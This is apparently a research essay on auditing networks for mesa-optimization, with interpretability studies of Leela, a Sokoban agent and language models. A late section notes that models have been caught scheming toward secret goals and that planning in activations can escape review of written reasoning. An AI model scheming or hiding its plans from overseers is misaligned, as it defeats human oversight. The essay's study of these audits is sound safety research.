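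Prompting seems less dependable than a program that makes the comparisons itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs enable language models to plan. When agents had to observe and act as they went, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time, and most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met. Adding a critic or a memory of earlier reflections to a basic loop of reasoning and acting didn't help.

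Even a well-designed comparison of possible actions can't make up for information the world model lacks. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent in a multiplayer game sampled several actions, had a language model predict the board after each, and chose the action with the best predicted result. This helped mainly when the language model had information about what the other players would do. Without it, considering more actions increased the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

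So the reply is right that some networks **can easily be made to search**, meaning that a short program or prompt would produce a system that performs runtime search. But this doesn't show that they **contain search**, meaning that they perform it by themselves. The map assistant can easily be made to search, but it doesn't contain search. The goal and the list of routes are in the program, so inspecting the assistant would reveal neither, and removing the program would stop the search.

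The boundary is harder to draw for a language model that writes out its reasoning. If a user asks it to list three plans and compare them, the prompt supplies part of the procedure. But if the model has learned in training to do this unasked, the search is part of how the trained model works, even if it takes many passes through the network and no single pass compares two plans.

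## Testing a network for mesa-optimization

An auditor who suspects that a trained network is a mesa-optimizer has to find out whether it runs a search of its own and what objective that search serves. Testing for a coherent world model can't reliably show whether a network searches, though it is an appealing first step because researchers have tests for coherence but no agreed test for search. It would be reliable only if all searching networks had coherent models and no other networks did, and the known cases don't fit this pattern.

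| | Searches | Doesn't search, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, coherent model | Constructed case: forward search on the correct five-street map. Missing: a network that learned both the model and the search. | Constructed case: the driver with a correct map in the glove compartment. Nearest network: the Othello network trained on random games. Missing: a direct check for search. |
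| Partial or incoherent model | Documented case: the Sokoban network. Missing: learned search with a model that fails a test of coherence. | Constructed case: a driver with a faulty map who follows three memorised turns. Nearest network: the Manhattan network trained on shortest paths. Missing: a study of how it picks each turn. |

Engineers have often combined search with a perfect model, but they supplied the model themselves, as in MCTSnet. The right-hand column relies mostly on a lack of evidence. Training never rewarded the Othello network for winning, so it put little pressure on the network to search, but the tests of the network's model can't rule out search. The Sokoban network's known rules are partial but consistent, so it shows that a network can search without a full simulator, but not that it can search with an incoherent model. Leela can't be placed in the table yet because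 nobody has measured how completely or coherently it models the results of moves.

### Two kinds of error

A test that requires a full simulator would miss the Sokoban network, because its path channels never compute the whole board that would result from an imagined push. If the test accepted any world model, it would flag the Othello network, which represents the board accurately but has no known use for a plan. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more networks that search.

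Invented figures can illustrate how much an auditor would learn by testing a network for a coherent world model. Suppose 20 of 100 networks search at runtime, and 10 of those 20 have coherent world models, as do 8 of the other 80. Finding a coherent model then raises the chance that a network searches from 20% to 56% (10 out of 18), while failing to find one lowers it only to 12% (10 out of 82). If coherent models were equally common in both groups, the result would not change the 20% estimate. Nobody has examined enough networks to replace these figures with real ones.

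A test may also fail because the auditor looked for the wrong thing. NicholasKees and janus point out that experiments often test a narrower hypothesis than the one researchers care about. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a network proposes candidate plans, but test only for plans in a format that a linear probe can read. In a transformer, the search may also be spread across layers. A layer can't pass information back to itself, so a network that evaluates candidates at several stages has to learn a separate evaluator for each.

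### What three studies of Leela found

Leela is a good network to practise on because its developers trained it to play chess, not to illustrate a theory of search. Jenner and colleagues showed that it represents a future move and that this representation influences its present move. To find positions where this was likely, they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed the ones that a weaker network could solve and the ones that Leela failed, which left about 22,500. Their probe reached 92% accuracy on Leela, but the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy with random weights, so most of the accuracy on Leela didn't come from the probe itself.

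They also traced how information about the future move reaches the present one. An attention head in Leela has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares, and each entry controls how much information passes between its two squares. In one head, a single entry often carries information from the square where the player's next move will land to the square where the present move lands. Setting that entry to zero cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together did much less damage.

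Another experiment bears more directly on whether Leela has a transition model. In 78 of Leela's 360 heads, attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the player's move after the current one was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's future square, except to the square it would come from. The rook heads could still carry information about the move itself, but not about what the rook would do after arriving. This lowered the log-odds of the correct current move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about how pieces move to compute what a future move would achieve. Its designers supplied some of that information, since the input for each square includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach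 from it in one move.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and say they didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz studied that question and also looked further ahead, to the seventh move of a line, which is the player's own fourth because the count includes the opponent's replies. Probes for the seventh move's landing square had low accuracy, though they did better than probes on a random network. Cruz thinks looking seven moves ahead is near Leela's limit.

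Leela's look-ahead mechanism varies with the position. The attention head with the important single entry matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, as when the player sacrifices a piece. In puzzles where the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. An auditor who studied only sacrifices could mistake one special-case mechanism for all of Leela's look-ahead.

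To study alternative lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles and altered the squares that matter to one line. Leela then often switched to the other line. This is the best evidence that Leela searches, since it suggests that two lines are available and that the prospects of each affect the choice. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could show how Leela evaluates the position at the end of each line. Without that, the alteration might only remove a pattern that favours one move, so that Leela plays the next-best move instead.

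Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's later layers seemed to override the winning move. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. When given the positions after the winning move and after Leela's chosen move, Leela's value head rated the first higher in 97% of cases.

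The training objective doesn't explain the override either. On these puzzles, the hand-written search that Leela learns to imitate gave the winning move an average of 93% of its visits. Leela's tendency to play safe probably works in ordinary games but fails in these unusual positions.

Leela's case shows that a network can contain a search whose result doesn't control what it does. The word "mesa-optimizer" tends to blur this difference between running a search and acting on its result. An auditor who found the look-ahead would wrongly predict that Leela would play the winning move, while one who only watched the games might credit it with an objective of playing safe and never learn that it had found the win.

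These studies find the squares where pieces will land and trace how information moves between those squares, but none shows that Leela simulates future boards. In one of Jenner and colleagues' examples, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Whether the rook's move is mate depends on the whole board after the knight is gone and the pawn has moved. Leela may have computed that board, or it may have combined the rook's future square with a few facts about nearby pieces.

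A direct test would check whether Leela represents future changes to the board. Researchers could train a probe to tell whether a square that is occupied now will be empty after the next two moves, then alter the information the probe reads and see whether Leela's choice of move changes as predicted. If the probe failed, Leela could still be searching with a partial model, as the Sokoban network does.

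### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the Sokoban network's plans through its weights. They say their work shows conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, which is the boldest claim about a learned search. The word "agentic" excludes transformers that fit a line to examples in a prompt, because they optimize something but don't act in a world.

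The case for mesa-optimization rests on the network's planning process and on a learned value function that differs from the training reward. The values in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for each step. The network appears to have its own objective, which leaves out this part of the training objective.

One objection is that the network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents. If timing decides between the routes, the network may have no objective that ranks them, only a process that tends to end with a good route.

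The forward search on the five-street map has the same property. The first route it finds to G has as few streets as possible, even though it never measures a route and checks only whether it has reached G. This is still a search with an explicit goal. The objection therefore doesn't disqualify the Sokoban network, but it narrows the objective that researchers can attribute to it, which is roughly to connect each box to a target by a possible path.

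The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that the network's objective differs from the training reward. The path values suggest that the objective doesn't include path length, but the network's ordinary behaviour suggests otherwise. Each is misleading by itself, because the network's choice depends on both the values and how the signals spread.

Choosing moves without accounting for the step penalty also lost the network little reward during training. Six extra pushes lose 0.6 points, compared with the 10 gained for solving the level, and the network tends to take short routes anyway. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network's estimate of its future reward probably comes from counting active squares in the path channels. If so, one of its outputs reflects something close to route length, but that output doesn't pick the moves.

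Other quirks make the objective harder to infer. The competition between directions isn't symmetrical, so the network can favour one of two equally good routes for reasons unrelated to reward. Moving the agent one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan in ways unrelated to which plan is best.

The network is a reasonable example of a small mesa-optimizer. It searches over routes, using the signals at targets and walls as its criterion, and training by reward alone produced both the search and the criterion. This falls short of proof because it depends on counting those signals as an explicit objective, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how explicit an objective must be. The network is also weak evidence for the danger that made the term famous, a system that competently pursues the wrong end. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference between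 its criterion and the training reward benign.

### Comparing the tests

The tests that researchers have used on these networks support quite different conclusions.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What could produce it without search |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for future actions | The activations contain information about later actions | Predictable behaviour, or information that the network never uses |
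| Change the plan | A planned action influences the present one | A single plan with no rival |
| Remove transition knowledge | The choice depends on knowing what actions do | A trained rule that uses the same knowledge |
| Allow extra computation | The choice improves as the network computes | A slow calculation of any other kind |
| Force a detour | The network copes with unusual states | A policy with broad training |
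| Change the goal | The goal steers the choice | A trained mapping from goal and state to action |

Probes are easy to run, but they need good controls. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always continues the series 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the task requires no planning. As a control in their study of rhymes, Ma and Rui tested probes on ordinary text. Their probes for the word eight tokens (words or parts of words) ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequencies. The much better results for rhymes therefore reflect something special about couplets, though not necessarily a plan.

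Interventions are more informative, but a poorly targeted one can make a real plan look unimportant. Attempts to redirect the Sokoban agent's own movement succeeded 20.7% of the time with directions from a probe, but 53.2% of the time when Taufeeque and colleagues altered the path channels directly. For box movements, the success rates were 82.5% and 86.3%.

An audit that tests one component at a time can miss a mechanism. In Gemma-3-27B, the one model that relied on the line break, Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to that position. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect. Replacing three together did almost nothing, but replacing five produced the other rhyme in 46% of attempts, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at that position.

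**Removing transition knowledge** is the most direct test of whether search needs a world model. It works best when the researcher can predict which choices should get worse. On the five-street map, removing B→D should change what a driver at S who searches for a route does, while removing A→C should not change the trip to G. A driver who recalls three turns would make the same turns after either removal. In a real network, one component may serve several purposes. Leela's rook heads probably help it detect present attacks as well as future ones, so worse play doesn't always mean that a search was damaged. Jenner and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking only the information that left the rook's future square.

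Testing a network with extra computation works only if the network can use it. The Sokoban network can compute for longer while the board stays the same, but Leela's policy network produces its output in one pass. Testing with detours can reveal that a network's map is faulty, as it did for the Manhattan networks, without revealing how the network uses the map.

**Changing the goal** is the only test in the table of both the objective and the search. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to take its target as an input, which would let researchers find and replace it. The Sokoban network suits this test because Taufeeque and colleagues have identified eight channels that mainly mark the targets. Researchers could write the target signal onto an empty floor square and erase it from the real target. If the network then pushed a box to the empty square by a new route, the signal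 would be serving as a goal for the planner. Moving the target in the picture is a weaker test, since training included targets in many places and a learned rule could respond to them.

A network can fail this test and still search. If training only ever used one goal, that goal may be built into many parts of the network, with no single signal to replace. But NicholasKees and janus note that even a system with one final goal may break its problem into smaller ones, and it would then need a search that accepts different targets.

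No single test in the table shows that a network compares candidate plans. The most convincing evidence would combine several tests. Researchers would find two candidate plans in the activations at once, lower the evaluation of the leading one, and see the network switch to the other. The Sokoban experiments with competing routes come closest, followed by Cruz's work on alternative lines.

### Plans in text and plans in activations

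Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are easier to audit, because anyone can read the text for plans and the aims behind them. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have caught models scheming, or working toward secret goals, in this way. But a search that takes place in the activations doesn't appear in the text. Written reasoning can also differ from the computation that produced the answer, so a harmless text doesn't prove that the model had no other plan.

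How much this matters depends on how much planning a model can do before it writes anything. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) isolates this ability by having a model find the path from the centre of a star graph to a given goal. The graph has several branches of equal length that look alike from the centre, so with five branches, guessing the first step works 20% of the time. A model that does better without writing anything down must have traced several connections internally. Lengthening the branches makes the task harder. The results bear on whether reading a model's reasoning is an adequate safeguard.

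The task measures depth better than search, because a model can solve it by following a single chain from the goal back to the centre, as the tree-climbing transformer does, without comparing any branches. Good performance would show that the model can carry out several hidden steps, as a mesa-optimizer would need to, but not that it has an objective of its own.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for hidden planning in more ordinary language, using five Qwen-3 models. In one task, the model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue "Now there". It should write "is", because the next word will be "1". Some of the smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The smallest model to succeed consistently at such tasks had 14 billion parameters.

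The researchers also tested whether the planned word affects the output directly or through other features. In the task where the model must write "an" before "accountant", they strengthened the features for "accountant" but froze all the others, and the benefit mostly disappeared. The planned word therefore has to activate other features, which then choose the right article. However, none of this involves a visible comparison of alternatives.

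Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in these models and take some reassurance from that, though the ability grew with size and all of the models are small by current standards. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct earlier words, even where its own choices would have been poor. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could increase the pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from its earlier choices.

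Their method needs a second set of networks, trained to translate the model's activations into readable features, and few of these are publicly available for large models. Probes and patching need fewer resources, and Ma and Rui applied them to models with up to 70 billion weights. But those methods test for a plan the researchers already know how to describe, such as a rhyme. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually won't know what the plan is about.
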